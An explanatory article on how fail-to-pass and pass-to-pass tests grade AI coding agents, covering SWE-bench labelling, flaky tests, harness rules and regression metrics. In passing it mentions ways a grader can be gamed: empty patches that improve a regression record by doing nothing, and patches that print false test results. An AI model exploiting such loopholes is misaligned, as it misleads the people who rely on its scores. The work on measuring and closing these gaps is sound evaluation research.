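# Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests as a check on what AI coding agents break

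## What the two sets of tests are and what each one asks

Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests are two sets of automated checks on a change to a computer program. A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and passes after a correct version of it, so it shows whether a new attempt at the change works. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after a correct change, so it shows whether a new attempt has broken something that already worked. Researchers use both sets to grade AI coding agents, and an agent gets credit for a change only if every test in both sets passes.

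### Tests, patches and regressions

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected answer. The test passes if the two match and fails if they differ or the program crashes. A project's tests together form its test suite, which anyone working on the project can usually run with one command.

Developers usually change a program by editing a few lines of it. The set of edits is a patch, and the code before the patch is the base version. A patch that fixes one thing can break another, sometimes in a file its author never opened. Programmers call it a regression when behaviour that worked before a change no longer works after it.

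The usual defence is to run the old tests again after every change. Many projects leave this to a continuous integration system, a service that merges developers' changes into the shared code, builds the program and runs the tests. In *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) examined three months of records from Google's system and counted about 20,000 separate breakages, all in changes that had gone through a first round of checks before entering the shared code. Close to half of the faulty changes broke only one test target (Google's name for a unit of tests that run together), so a spot check could easily miss the damage.

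An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It works in a copy of a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. A person gives it a request in ordinary language, often an issue, which is a ticket where a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. The agent looks for the relevant code, edits it, usually runs some tests, and stops when it judges the work finished. It produces a patch, as a human developer would.

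A grader needs tests that the agent did not write, because the tests an agent runs itself are weak evidence that its patch is right. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of graded tasks) in which agents extend a program stage by stage. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

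### A price with a comma in it

Suppose an online shop has a function called `parse_price`, which converts the text of a price into a number. It reads "4.99" as 4.99. It also reads "12,50", a format used in much of Europe, as 12.5, because it treats a comma before exactly two final digits as a decimal mark. It crashes on "1,299". A customer reports the crash, and an agent is assigned to fix it.

The agent's patch deletes every comma before converting the text. "1,299" now comes out as 1299 and the crash is gone, but "12,50" comes out as 1250, a hundred times the real price. Working from the same report, the shop's own developers wrote a fix that deletes a comma only if exactly three digits follow it. Their version is the reference fix, the human solution that a grader uses to sort the tests. The suite has four tests for this function, including one for a currency sign that the function can't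 read yet.

| Input | Expected result | Base version | After the reference fix | After the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,299" | 1299 | fails | passes | passes |
| "12,50" | 12.5 | passes | passes | fails |
| "4.99" | 4.99 | passes | passes | passes |
| "€5" | 5 | fails | fails | fails |

A test can pass or fail before a patch and pass or fail after it, which makes four possible transitions. The agent's patch produces all four. The thousands test goes from fail to pass because the bug is fixed. The test on "4.99" goes from pass to pass. The currency test goes from fail to fail, since neither the report nor the patch dealt with currency signs. The decimal-comma test goes from pass to fail, which is the regression.

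However, a grader's test labels come from the reference fix, regardless of what the agent does. The decimal-comma test still passes after the reference fix, so it is a pass-to-pass (P2P) test, and the agent has broken it. The thousands test is the only fail-to-pass (F2P) test.

A test can also go from pass to fail under the reference fix, usually because the developers intended it. If the shop had decided to stop accepting decimal commas, the developers' patch would have made the "12,50" test fail, and it would be unfair to hold an agent to a rule the shop had dropped. Tests that fail both before and after the reference fix are no use for grading either, because a correct patch need not change their results.

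Neither set of tests is enough on its own. With only the F2P test, the agent's patch would get full marks, but so would a far worse `parse_price` that ignores its input and always returns 1299. With only the P2P tests, an empty patch would get full marks, because unchanged code still passes the tests it passed before. *TDAD* (2026), a study of how to reduce the regressions that coding agents cause, leaves empty patches out of its P2P evaluation because counting them would let an agent improve its regression record by doing nothing.

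### From regression testing to SWE-bench

The pass-to-pass half of the idea is decades old and is known as regression testing. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, describe it as a way to gain confidence that a change does not disturb the existing, unchanged part of a program. The simplest method, which they call "retest-all", is to run every old test again. They credit Leung and White with the first systematic treatment, which separated old tests worth running again from obsolete ones, such as tests whose expected answer is wrong because the specification has changed. The "12,50" test would be obsolete in a shop that had stopped using decimal commas. Leung and White also had a class for tests that still need to be written for new specifications, which would include an F2P test for a newly requested feature.

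The two kinds of test came to be used together to judge machine-written patches in a field called automated program repair. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) presented a method later known as GenProg. It makes many randomly edited copies of a faulty program, keeps the copies that do well on the tests, and edits and recombines those for further rounds. The user supplies negative test cases, which the program fails because of the bug, and positive test cases, which it passes and which represent behavior it must keep.

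Their opening example is similar to `parse_price`. A small program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever. One possible "repair" deletes the whole calculation, prints the second number and exits. This version passes the negative test, but given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029 instead of 21, so a single positive test on that pair is enough to reject it.

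Weimer and colleagues scored each copy with a weighted sum:

score = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

The divisor program had five positive tests and one negative test, so the original scores 5 and the wrecked version scores at least 10. Despite its higher score, the wrecked version isn't accepted as the answer, because the search succeeds only when a copy passes every test, for a score of 15. Graders of AI agents later adopted the same all-or-nothing rule.

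Their experiments on real programs also showed that the repair depends heavily on which positive tests the user supplies. One program was a small web server with a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, the kind a browser sends when somebody submits a form. With six positive tests, one of them a POST request, the method closed the hole and the server went on accepting forms. When the researchers removed the POST test and ran the search again, the repair disabled POST, and every such request got an error message. They point out that this is not unreasonable as an emergency measure, though anyone who needed the forms would call it a regression. The method also removed features that no positive test covered in two other programs, repairing a source-code formatter by removing its handling of one style of comment and a Tetris game by dropping players' personal preference files.

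Engineers in industry were meanwhile tracking the same transitions under other names. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017) called a move from pass to fail a "breakage" and a move from fail to pass a "fix". They studied 5.5 million test targets over one month in 2016. After they excluded flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, only 1.23% of the targets had shown a breakage or a fix. Nearly every old test passes again on nearly every change, so a P2P set that mostly stays green is behaving normally and is useful for the rare failures it catches.

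The present labels became standard for AI agents through *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real issue with the pull request (a change that a developer submits for the project to accept) that resolved it. The researchers ran the tests before and after the developers' change and recorded all four transitions, but they grade only on F2P and P2P tests. The median task has one F2P test and 51 P2P tests, so most of the tests check behaviour that isn't described in the issue.

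One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that `HuberRegressor`, a statistical model, crashed when the input data consisted of true/false values. The single F2P test runs the model on such data. Nine P2P tests check other parts of the model's behaviour, including its iteration limit and its handling of weighted samples. A patch by Claude 2, one of the stronger language models of 2023, passed all ten tests.

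Another task, involving the documentation generator Sphinx, went wrong in much the same way as `parse_price`. The issue was that a section came out badly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed as a result.

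OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) kept both labels for a set of 500 tasks screened by human developers, and hid the tests from the agent. Model developers routinely reported scores on that set until February 2026, when OpenAI advised against it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because the tasks were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen them or their solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but had withdrawn that recommendation by July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The labels remain in use, including in *TDAD* and *FeatureArc*.

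### Why a broken pass-to-pass test is a side effect

A side effect here means a change that an agent causes and that was neither requested nor needed to fulfil the request. (AI safety researchers use the term more broadly, for anything an agent disturbs in its surroundings while pursuing a goal.) A change that breaks a P2P test normally meets both conditions. The customer who reported the crash on "1,299" did not ask for decimal commas to stop working. The reference fix shows that the repair didn't require this either, since the developers fixed the crash and the "12,50" test still passed. Without a reference fix, someone could always argue that the old behaviour had to change.

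*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) defines regressions in nearly these terms, as cases in which the agent implements the request but breaks behaviour it was not asked to change. In the study, agents work through chains of requests on the same codebase. One request required GPT-5.6 to make some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) stackable, so that several could be applied at once. The model checked the project's history and found that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, or saved change. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. But that commit was the model's own work on an earlier request. After the redesign, two tests for that request failed.

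This makes the side effect measurable, because a program can run the tests and count the failures without anybody having to read the patch or guess what the agent intended. The count misses any broken behaviour that nobody wrote a test for, as the example of the web server without its POST test shows. The pass-to-pass tests also miss some regressions that the fail-to-pass tests catch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found regressions in 1,329 places, and in 1,251 of them an older test that should have kept passing failed. The other 78 were found only because a new test, written for the current request, also exercised the old behaviour. A fail-to-pass failure can therefore conceal a regression, so a grader who wants to count every regression also has to check why those tests failed.

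## Building the two sets from runs before and after a fix

To sort a project's tests into the two sets, a grader runs them first without the reference fix and then with it. Jimenez and colleagues automated this for SWE-bench, and their procedure was the starting point for several later benchmarks.

### From a pull request to two lists of tests

Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from their 12 Python projects. They kept those that were merged, resolved at least one issue and edited at least one test file, which left 11,407 candidates. The edited test file matters because developers who fix a bug often add a test for it in the same pull request, and that test is the natural F2P test.

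A script then divides the edits in each pull request by file. Edits to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path become the test patch, and all other edits become the reference fix. Suppose the shop's developers fixed `parse_price` in a pull request that changed two files. The new rule about commas in `prices.py` is the reference fix, and the added test for "1,299" in `tests/test_prices.py` is the test patch.

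The tests also need an environment to run in, with the right versions of Python and of the libraries that the project uses. Jimenez and colleagues built one by hand for each release of each project. A single environment per project would not have suited the older releases, and one per task would have been too much work. For each candidate, a program then goes through six steps:

1. Reset the repository to the base version, the commit that the pull request started from.
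2. Install the project.
3. Apply the test patch, so that the new tests are present but the fix is not.
4. Run the test files that the test patch edits, and save the log.
5. Apply the reference fix.
6. Run the same test files again, and save a second log.

A parser for each project extracts the test results from the logs, and each test's label depends on whether it passed or failed before and after the fix.

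The first run combines old code with new tests because the test patch goes in before it. A newly added test that the old code already passes becomes a P2P test. An old test can become an F2P test if the developers changed its expected answer. If the shop had decided to reject decimal commas and edited the "12,50" test to expect an error, that test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

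About half of the candidates dropped out because one of the six steps failed. The researchers also discarded candidates that had no F2P test or whose tests seemed to depend on names that did not exist yet. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in five candidates and one in 40 pull requests. The share varied a lot between projects. The researchers kept 44 of 84 candidates from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, but only 11 of 107 from the web framework Flask.

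The medians are one F2P test and 51 P2P tests per task, but both numbers vary widely. A few tasks have many more F2P tests, up to 1,633, which raises the mean to 9.1. The number of P2P tests depends on the project, averaging about 33 per task in Flask and 242 in the plotting library Matplotlib.

### Only the test files that the developers touched

In step 4, the test command runs every test, old and new, in the files in the test patch, and nothing from the rest of the suite. The P2P set therefore consists almost entirely of old tests that share a file with a test the developers added or edited.

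The sample is good enough for `parse_price`, since the "12,50" test is in `tests/test_prices.py` next to the new one. But suppose the shop also imports price lists from European suppliers, and the import code calls `parse_price`. If the only test with a decimal comma were in `tests/test_import.py`, the grader would never run it, because the developers' pull request did not touch that file. The agent's patch would count as resolved even though a test in the repository could have exposed the regression.

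The rule makes some sense because tests close to an edit are probably the most likely to break, and a few files run much faster than a large suite. However, side effects often appear in code that nobody was thinking about. Tests for that code tend to be in other files, so the rule lets some wrong patches through.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, chose the opposite rule for 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. They run the full test suite before and after the fix, partly to detect unintended side effects. When they tried seven models on 300 of the tasks, they found patches that fixed the issue correctly but broke tests in unrelated parts of the code. They acknowledge that some of these tests may reject valid solutions, but say that such failures often point to real regressions.

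A team that checks an agent's work on the team's own code can label the whole test suite and decide separately how much of it to run for each patch. It doesn't need to copy SWE-bench here.

### Tests that the reference fix breaks, and tests that cannot start

Some tests in the touched files pass before the reference fix and fail after it. Usually the developers intended this, but they may have caused a regression, and the logs look the same in both cases. Either way, these tests are not a fair standard for an agent.

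SWE-bench drops any test that passed before the fix but fails after it, and keeps the task. An agent that repeats the developers' own regression is therefore not penalized for it. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collection of Python tasks, drops the whole task if any test in the test patch fails after the fix, whether or not it passed before. This stricter rule leaves fewer tasks, but their reference runs have no failures in those tests.

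Failing tests are often at fault themselves, even in ordinary development. In *Continuous Integration Build Failures in Practice*, Labuschagne (2016) found that developers resolved 19.4% of the build failures in the study by changing only test code, and that 12.8% of the failures came from tests with unpredictable results.

Another problem is that some tests fail before the fix only because they could not run. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, call this "error2pass". In their example, a pull request to attrs, a Python library for writing classes, added a function called `to_bool` and edited a test file to import it. On the base version, the import fails and the test framework crashes while collecting the tests, so none of them run. With the fix, all 21 tests pass.

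The logs show a change from failure to success, but grading an agent on it would be unfair. The agent can't see the test file, so it might write a correct function but call it `to_boolean`. The import would then crash again and the patch would fail. To find out how common such cases are, Guo and colleagues compared an automatic check with their own reading of the logs for 1,030 candidate tasks. The automatic check used only the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, which is zero if it succeeded. It accepted 778 tasks, of which 60 (7.7%) were error-to-pass cases.

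Such a crash also keeps valid tests out of the P2P set. Tests for older functions in the same file can't run before the fix either, so a simple comparison of the logs would label them F2P. If an agent then broke one of those functions, the failure would look like an incomplete fix instead of a regression. Running the old test files on the base version before applying the test patch would recover the right labels.

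SWE-bench avoids the problem by discarding any task whose first log contains an import error or an attribute error, which Python raises when a name doesn't exist. This excludes many feature requests, since a new feature often introduces new names. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov and colleagues instead extract the names and signatures of the functions and classes that the tests use, so that the task description can include them.

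### Labelling without a reference fix

In everyday use there is no reference fix, because a developer gives the agent an issue that nobody has solved yet. The developer can still run the suite on the base version and treat the tests that pass as candidates for the P2P set, leaving out those that fail because they can't detect regressions. Without a run after the fix, though, someone has to decide which of the passing tests check behavior that the request is meant to change.

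*Agentless* (2024) describes a repair system that uses a language model to decide which passing tests to leave out of the P2P set. The system first runs all existing tests on the base version and keeps those that pass. From these, the model picks out tests that a correct fix might have to change, and the rest serve as the P2P set. The system runs them against up to 40 candidate patches and keeps the patches with the fewest failures. A patch can be kept even if it fails some tests, so a test that every correct patch must break does little harm if it stays in the set by mistake.

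With these unofficial labels, the system solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. With SWE-bench's official P2P lists, it would have solved 98. The loss is small, but the comparison covers only the final score of one system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It doesn't show how many of the labels were right.

For `parse_price`, the tests on "12,50" and "4.99" are candidates for the pass-to-pass set because both pass on the base version. The currency test fails there, so it is excluded. Suppose the suite also contains a test that expects `parse_price("1,299")` to raise an error, because a developer once noticed the limitation and recorded it. This test also passes on the base version, so it is a third candidate, but the customer wants this behaviour changed. If the test stays in the set, every correct patch will fail it.

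*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls tests that pass on faulty code and fail on the correct version "fault-enforcing". They are especially risky when a language model writes tests for code that already contains the fault, because the model can treat the faulty behaviour as intended. A pass on the base version shows only what the code does now, not whether that behaviour is correct.

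The customer reported a crash on "1,299" and did not mention decimal commas. A hasty reader might still take the request to mean that commas should now always be treated as thousands separators and remove the "12,50" test, which would let the agent's faulty patch pass.

*SWE-sweep* (2026), a study of whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, includes a useful rule for judging whether a pull request contradicts an old test. A contradiction requires the same test function, arguments and setup, but a different expected result. If the input has also changed, the new test is a different case. Deleting a test or marking it as a known failure doesn't count as a contradiction, because neither edit replaces the old expected value with a new one. The default is to assume no contradiction unless one is plainly visible.

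The same standard works before a fix exists. A test should leave the P2P set only if the request requires a different result for the same input, as it does for "1,299" but not for "12,50". Keeping a test when in doubt also makes mistakes easier to find. If a test is wrongly kept, a correct patch will fail it and somebody will look into the failure, but if a test is wrongly removed, nobody will notice the regression it would have caught. Keeping tests also saves work, because a person has to judge only the tests that a patch breaks.

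The F2P set usually needs a new test, because the existing suite rarely contains one for a newly reported bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) examined cases where old tests did not help an agent, and found that the main cause was tests that covered general functionality but missed the specific faulty behaviour. Agentless has a model write 40 candidate tests that should reproduce the issue, runs them on the base version of the code, discards those that don't reproduce it, and picks the test that occurs most often. This confirms that the test fails before the fix, but nobody can check that it passes afterwards until a correct fix exists, so a test that fails for the wrong reason may go unnoticed.

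*DEIA* (2026), a method for repairing crashes in apps for Huawei's HarmonyOS, treats the evidence for each new test more strictly. Its F2P checks start from the reported crash and record the exception, the likely trigger and the required device state. An old crash log does not count as a run of the faulty version, and if the tester's device can't reach the trigger, the result is "inconclusive". For the P2P checks, the tester looks for valid behaviour that the patch might change, typically in a new guard (a condition that stops the code early), a default value or a data conversion. The agent's patch to `parse_price` changes how every text with a comma is converted, so this method should lead a tester to try "12,50" even if the shop had no such test.

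Developers can miss a change's side effects even when they know its purpose. *Testora* (2025) presents a tool that compares the effects of a pull request with its stated purpose. The tool found 19 regressions in real projects that the developers had not noticed when they merged the changes, and 13 were still in the latest version of the code. The developers confirmed one of those 13 as a bug but decided not to fix it, because it was unlikely to matter in practice and the fix would have affected a lot of code.

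### How flaky tests create false regressions

All these labels are reliable only if a test always gives the same result on the same code. Flaky tests can give different results on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing or on a website that is sometimes slow. Even a very low rate of chance failures becomes a problem when there are many tests and the patch has to pass them all.

Suppose a P2P set has 500 tests, each of which fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. An agent submits a patch that breaks nothing. The probability that at least one test fails anyway is

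1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

so the grader reports a false regression in about 39% of runs. With 51 tests, the SWE-bench median, the figure is about 5%. Running the full suite catches more side effects than running a few files, but it also produces more false regressions.

Chance failures can also produce wrong labels. A test that fails by chance in the run before the fix and passes in the run after it gets an F2P label, although it has nothing to do with the request. If the task has no real F2P test, an agent can then pass by doing nothing. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 account of cleaning up training tasks for agents, recommends checking for this by grading an empty patch, which should fail. In one collection, this check found tasks that the grader marked as solved without any edits.

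Estimates of flakiness in agent benchmarks differ widely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same patch. Some of these suites occasionally failed the reference fix.

A more recent study, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), found far less randomness for a fixed set of patches in a fixed environment. It repeated 1,929 recorded evaluations of coding agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified six times each. Three of the runs used four processors and three used a quarter of one, to see whether a slow machine would cause failures. Only two evaluations, both of the same task, gave different results from one run to another. The two studies are not directly comparable, since they used different sets of tasks and the earlier one sampled many patches per task, which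 made flaky tests more likely to show up.

The environment mattered more. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six new runs gave the same verdict, but it differed from the original. Seven of these followed a revision of the official list of tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the researchers' isolated machines could not reach. The other seven, all on one task from the web framework Django, remain unexplained and disappeared when the researchers moved to a second machine. Rebuilding the stored environments changed 16 verdicts (0.83%). Anyone who updates the environment should therefore repeat the labelling runs, because the old labels may no longer hold.

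An environment can also work for the reference fix but not for other valid patches. Ding and colleagues tried grading without a network connection, using only the libraries that the reference fix needed. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks they chose. But of 15 patches written by agents that had passed the official grading, six failed every time, and all six passed again once the researchers supplied the library versions they required. This shows that a successful run of the reference fix is not enough to validate an environment, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

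### What repeated runs cure and what they hide

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to rerun them, which can identify unstable tasks to remove before a benchmark goes into use. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task for *SWE-rebench V2* three times and kept those with identical results, which reduced the set from 33,049 tasks to 32,079, a loss of 2.9%. Prime Intellect ran the reference fixes of several collections and retried failures up to ten times to separate flaky tasks from permanently broken ones. It dropped 56 of the 4,578 tasks in one collection, R2E-Gym, mostly because their tests were sensitive to timing or the network.

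Tests can give consistent results and still be flawed. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) ran its reference tests several times, discarded tasks with inconsistent results, and had people check that each fail-to-pass test was relevant and not too broad. OpenAI still judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

Three runs also miss most rare flakiness. A test that fails on average once in 20 runs has only a 14% chance of failing at least once in three. More runs on the same machine may not help, because some tests are flaky only under particular conditions. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky and ran them on different hardware. Only 62 gave inconsistent results there, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs.

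The other place for repeated runs is grading. When a P2P test fails after an agent's patch, the grader can run it again and report a regression only if it fails a second time. In the example with 500 tests, this reduces the chance of a false regression from 39% to about 0.05%. Developers do the same with whole builds, often with good reason. According to *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), more than two-thirds of the builds that developers reran had a different outcome on another run. (They presumably rerun the builds they already suspect, so the figure for all builds would be lower.)

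However, requiring a test to fail several times in a row hides real faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose a patch introduces a fault that makes one test fail in 30% of runs. A grader that requires two failures in a row catches the fault only 9% of the time, and one that requires three catches it less than 3% of the time.

Agents do write patches like this. *Large Language Monkeys* found two tasks that involve Python sets, which store items in no particular order. The reference fixes sort the items explicitly, but some of the models' patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order. The fault was in the patches, not the tests. To settle inconsistent results, the researchers ran the tests 11 times and took the majority result. This method is reasonable when the test is to blame, but about 92% of the time it would accept a patch that fails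 in 30% of runs.

A better approach is to rerun any test that fails after the patch on the same machine, for example 20 times with the patch and 20 times without it. If the patch introduced a fault that makes the test fail 30% of the time, the test would fail about six times with the patch and never without it. A test that was already flaky should fail about equally often on both versions. The reruns take more computing time, but only for tests that have failed at least once.

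Error messages can also help distinguish chance failures from real defects. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) studied 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects and found that their chance failures are very repetitive, so a new one often matches an earlier one. A failure with an unfamiliar message is worth investigating even if the test is known to be flaky, since flaky tests can detect real defects too.

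## Running the tests and scoring the result

Once every test has a label, a program called a harness can grade any patch for the task. It applies the patch to the base version, runs both sets of tests and computes a verdict. SWE-bench publishes its harness code, which shows many small details that a short description leaves out, such as what happens when a test doesn't run.

### Grading one patch

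According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, grading takes six steps:

1. Start a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds the base version and the libraries it needs. Anything the agent installed or left behind in its own copy is gone.
2. Apply the agent's patch. Models sometimes get the surrounding lines slightly wrong, so the harness tries up to four commands, some more forgiving than others, and resets the files between attempts. If the patch can't be applied at all, grading stops there.
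3. Run a script that adds the developers' test files and runs the tests, with a time limit if the user sets one.
4. Save the output as a log, and extract the name and status of each test.
5. Look up every F2P and P2P test in the results and record a success or a failure.
6. Compute the verdict.

The agent's patch to `parse_price` passes the only fail-to-pass test and one of the two pass-to-pass tests. The currency test is on neither list, so the harness ignores it.

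Some tests neither pass nor fail. A test missing from the log normally counts as a failure on either list, but for six JavaScript projects the harness checks only for reported failures, so a missing test counts as a pass. A skipped test counts as a failure on the F2P list, because otherwise a patch that caused every F2P test to be skipped would get full marks. On the P2P list, a skipped test counts as a pass. That is reasonable when the test has nothing to do with the patch, but it could hide a regression if the patch caused the skip.

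The harness also compares the log with the test command's exit code to guard against patches that print false results. If the log contains signs that the machine ran out of memory or lost its network connection, the harness flags a probable environment fault. The task still counts as unresolved, so a run on an unreliable machine lowers an agent's score.

### Six outcomes and one verdict

Let F2P stand for the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch, and P2P for the share of pass-to-pass tests that still pass. The rule is:

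| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| F2P = 1 and P2P = 1 | full |
| 0 < F2P < 1 and P2P = 1 | partial |
| anything else | no |

A task counts as resolved only if its status is full, meaning the patch passes every fail-to-pass (F2P) and pass-to-pass (P2P) test. If a task has no P2P tests, the harness sets its P2P score to 1, so no patch for that task can show a regression. *Longtail-SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, still requires an attempt to pass every test in both sets.

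The patch to `parse_price` has F2P = 1 and P2P = 0.5, so its status is "no". A patch that only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment would get the same status. Oddly, the scoring also ranks a patch that passes one of ten F2P tests and breaks nothing ("partial") above one that passes all ten but breaks one old test ("no").

The strict rule makes sense for deciding whether to accept a patch, since few developers want a fix that breaks something else. It is much less useful for finding out how an agent fails. In an appendix, Jimenez and colleagues split the results into six outcomes. These are their counts for the 1,078 patches by Claude 2 that the harness could apply:

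| | All F2P tests pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All P2P tests pass | 110 | 15 | 471 |
| At least one P2P test fails | 26 | 20 | 436 |

Only the 110 patches in the first cell count as resolved. Of the other 968, 486 broke no P2P test and 482 broke at least one. Among the 136 patches that made the requested change, 26 (19%) also caused a regression. We can't infer much about current agents from Claude 2's rates, but anyone with the test logs can make the same table for a newer model.

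Sorting failures by stage is less informative. *GameSWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on running games, divides 617 unresolved attempts into those that changed nothing, those that failed before any test ran, those that failed an F2P test, and those that failed something later, such as a P2P test. An attempt that fails an F2P test and also breaks old behaviour goes into the F2P group. If Claude 2's patches were sorted this way, only 26 of the 482 harmful ones would be counted as regressions.

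### Separate rates for fixing and breaking

It is better to measure the two things separately. *TDAD* defines three rates that do this:

- F2P-only success rate = tasks where every F2P test passes / all tasks
- test-level regression rate = broken P2P tests / all P2P tests run
- task-level regression rate = patches that break at least one P2P test / all non-empty patches

The study calls the first of these the "resolution rate", but this rate does not count P2P failures, so it is not always comparable with SWE-bench's share of resolved tasks.

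Suppose an agent attempts five tasks with these results:

| Task | F2P tests passed | P2P tests broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 0 of 50 | resolved |
| B | 2 of 2 | 10 of 200 | unresolved |
| C | 0 of 1 | 0 of 40 | unresolved |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0 of 60 | unresolved |
| E (empty patch) | 0 of 1 | none of 150 run | unresolved |

The agent resolved one task in five (20%), but its F2P-only success rate is 40% because it also passed task B's F2P tests. The same ten broken tests give a test-level regression rate of 2.9% (10/350) and a task-level rate of 25% (one patch in four).

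Both regression rates exclude the empty patch, which would otherwise lower them to 2.0% and 20%. But excluding empty patches means the rates can rise when an agent gives up on a task, even if it breaks no additional tests. If the agent had also given up on task C, where its patch did no harm, the test-level rate would rise to 10/310, or 3.2%, and the task-level rate to one in three.

The percentage of patches that break something can rise even when the number falls, as it did in the *TDAD* experiment, which gave an agent a map of the tests most at risk from its edits. Without the map, 26 of 86 patches broke something (30%). With it, the agent left more tasks without a patch, and 25 of 74 patches broke something (34%). A report should therefore give the counts and the number of empty patches alongside the rates.

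The test-level rate also gives more weight to tasks with many tests, such as Task B, which supplies 200 of the 350 tests in the example. Averaging the four patches' individual rates would give 1.25% instead of 2.9%. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) averages this way for F2P tests so that every task counts equally. *TDAD* prefers the pooled rate for regressions because breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. That is often true, but the number of failed tests is only a rough guide to severity. A misspelled import that any developer would notice at once can make hundreds of tests fail, while a wrong price that costs the shop a lot of money might fail only one.

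Average pass rates for old tests can look reassuring for almost any agent. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 119 tasks from scientific software. Each agent kept an average of between 94.9% and 97.5% of the previously passing hidden tests working, but the share of tasks where every hidden test passed ranged from 14.3% to 47.9%. GLM-5.2 preserved the most old tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the largest share of failing tests, and Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks.

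An average of 97% could mean that every patch breaks 3% of its old tests, or that three patches in 100 break all of theirs. The task-level rate distinguishes these cases, which matters to a team deciding whether to trust an agent.

### Choosing a weight for regressions

People who compare agents usually want a single number. *TDAD* suggests

net score = resolution rate − α × regression rate

with α greater than 1, on the grounds that a regression costs more than a missed fix. It does not fix a value for α or specify which regression rate to use, and the second choice can matter more than the first. With α = 2 and F2P-only success as the resolution rate, the agent in the example scores 40% − 2 × 2.9% = 34% if the grader subtracts the test-level rate. If the grader subtracts the share of all tasks with a harmful patch, which is 20%, the score is zero.

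The second version is easier to interpret because both parts are shares of the same five tasks. The weight α is the number of successful fixes the grader would give up to avoid one harmful patch. Task B, which the agent fixed while breaking ten tests, contributes 1 − α. This is negative when α is above 1, which matches the view that such a patch is worse than no patch. SWE-bench's stricter definition of resolved would penalize task B twice, because the patch would get no credit for the fix and would still lose α.

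Now compare a more cautious agent that solves task A and submits nothing for the rest. Its net score is 20% whatever the weight, while the first agent's is 40% − α × 20%. The two are equal at α = 1. Anyone who sets α to 2 has therefore decided that the cautious agent is better, even though it fixed half as many tasks. In general, two agents with resolution rates r₁ and r₂ and regression rates g₁ and g₂ tie at

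α = (r₁ − r₂) / (g₁ − g₂)

Reporting this value lets readers apply their own weight. A weight below 1 may be reasonable for a prototype where a developer reviews every change, but it should probably be far higher for software that handles payments. A single weight treats all harmful patches as equally bad, so it can't replace looking at what they broke.

### A score based on precision and recall

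*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines fixing and breaking in a different way. Its 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, come from seven open-source projects. An agent works through a project's milestones in dependency order, building on its own earlier code. The average milestone has 17.1 F2P tests and 6,218 P2P tests, so there are many opportunities to detect a regression.

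For each milestone, the researchers compute

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where "required" is the number of F2P tests, "fixed" is the number of those that the agent made pass, and "broken" is the number of P2P tests that it made fail. The added 1 prevents a division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The score is the harmonic mean of the other two measures, which stays low if either of them is low. The researchers average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

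In the five-task example, task B has a recall of 1, a precision of 3/13 and a score of 0.38. Task D, where the agent fixed one of four tests and broke nothing, scores 0.40. Task C scores 0. All three count as unresolved under SWE-bench's rule, but this score separates the two partial successes from the patch that achieved nothing. However, if recall is 0, the score is 0 whether the agent broke nothing or broke every test.

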